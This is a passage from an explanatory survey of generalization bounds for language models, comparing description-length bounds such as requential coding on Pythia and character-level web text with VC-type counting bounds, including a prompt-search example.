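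In their worked example, a model has 20 training tokens per weight and each weight can be rounded to three bits, so the gap is at most about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the guaranteed loss is at most about 3.8 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 45 tokens instead of 50,000. They also evaluated the bound for Pythia, a series of open models, using four-bit weights, and found that the bound improved as the models grew.

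In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found much shorter descriptions by encoding the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text from its own predictions, and a teacher model, trained on real text, selects one for the student to learn from. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random seed can generate the same candidates, so the description only has to record which one the teacher chose at each step. This takes very few bits when the two models nearly agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the total is close to one bit per weight. Going from three bits per weight to one lowers the two main terms in the formula above from about 1.6 to 0.6 nats.

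They tested this on web text split into single characters, with a vocabulary of 96, for which uniform random guessing gives a loss of 4.56 nats. With 2 billion training characters, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. With 20 characters per weight, the bound on the gap was 0.26 nats for the largest of these models. The bound also correctly predicted that repeating a small dataset leads to overfitting, and it was best after about one pass through the data.

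The guarantee applies to the student, which only approximates the teacher. Producing the description would take an impractical amount of computation, but calculating the bound requires only the description's length, which Qiu and colleagues calculate from the disagreement between the two models. Like the bound of Finzi and colleagues, this bound applies to new tokens after the training contexts and does not directly cover new documents.

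The same approach works for later stages of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the pretrained model as given and encodes only the change in its weights.

### Are VC-type bounds still worth keeping?

The main objection to VC-type bounds is that they are too coarse. Kratsios and colleagues, who proved that nearly every fixed feedforward architecture has finite VC dimension, conclude that this property cannot distinguish between standard architectures. They recommend comparing architectures by their symmetries, their built-in biases and how well they train. Adding weights also raises the count and loosens the bound, yet larger language models often generalise better. The description-length bounds of Qiu and colleagues reflect this improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the more limited criticism that uniform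 bounds can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data exactly.

Plain counting is still useful when the set of choices is small. For example, a developer may keep a language model fixed and search for the best 20-token prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,257, ln N is about 217, so 1,000 test questions limit the gap to 33 percentage points for every possible prompt. The bound soon becomes useless for longer prompts or fewer questions, as *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out. Weights that favour prompts suited to the data can then give a tighter bound.

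VC-type bounds also have two advantages over description-length bounds. First, they apply before training and cover every weight setting the method might choose, including settings with no short description. Second, they have a converse. If the VC dimension is much larger than the sample, every learning method will do badly on some distribution of examples. A long description, by contrast, does not prove that a network will generalise badly, since a shorter one may exist.

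Neither kind of bound explains why training on real data leads to networks with short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results. They can infer from the training curve that a model contains relatively little information, but they can't explain why the curve has that shape.
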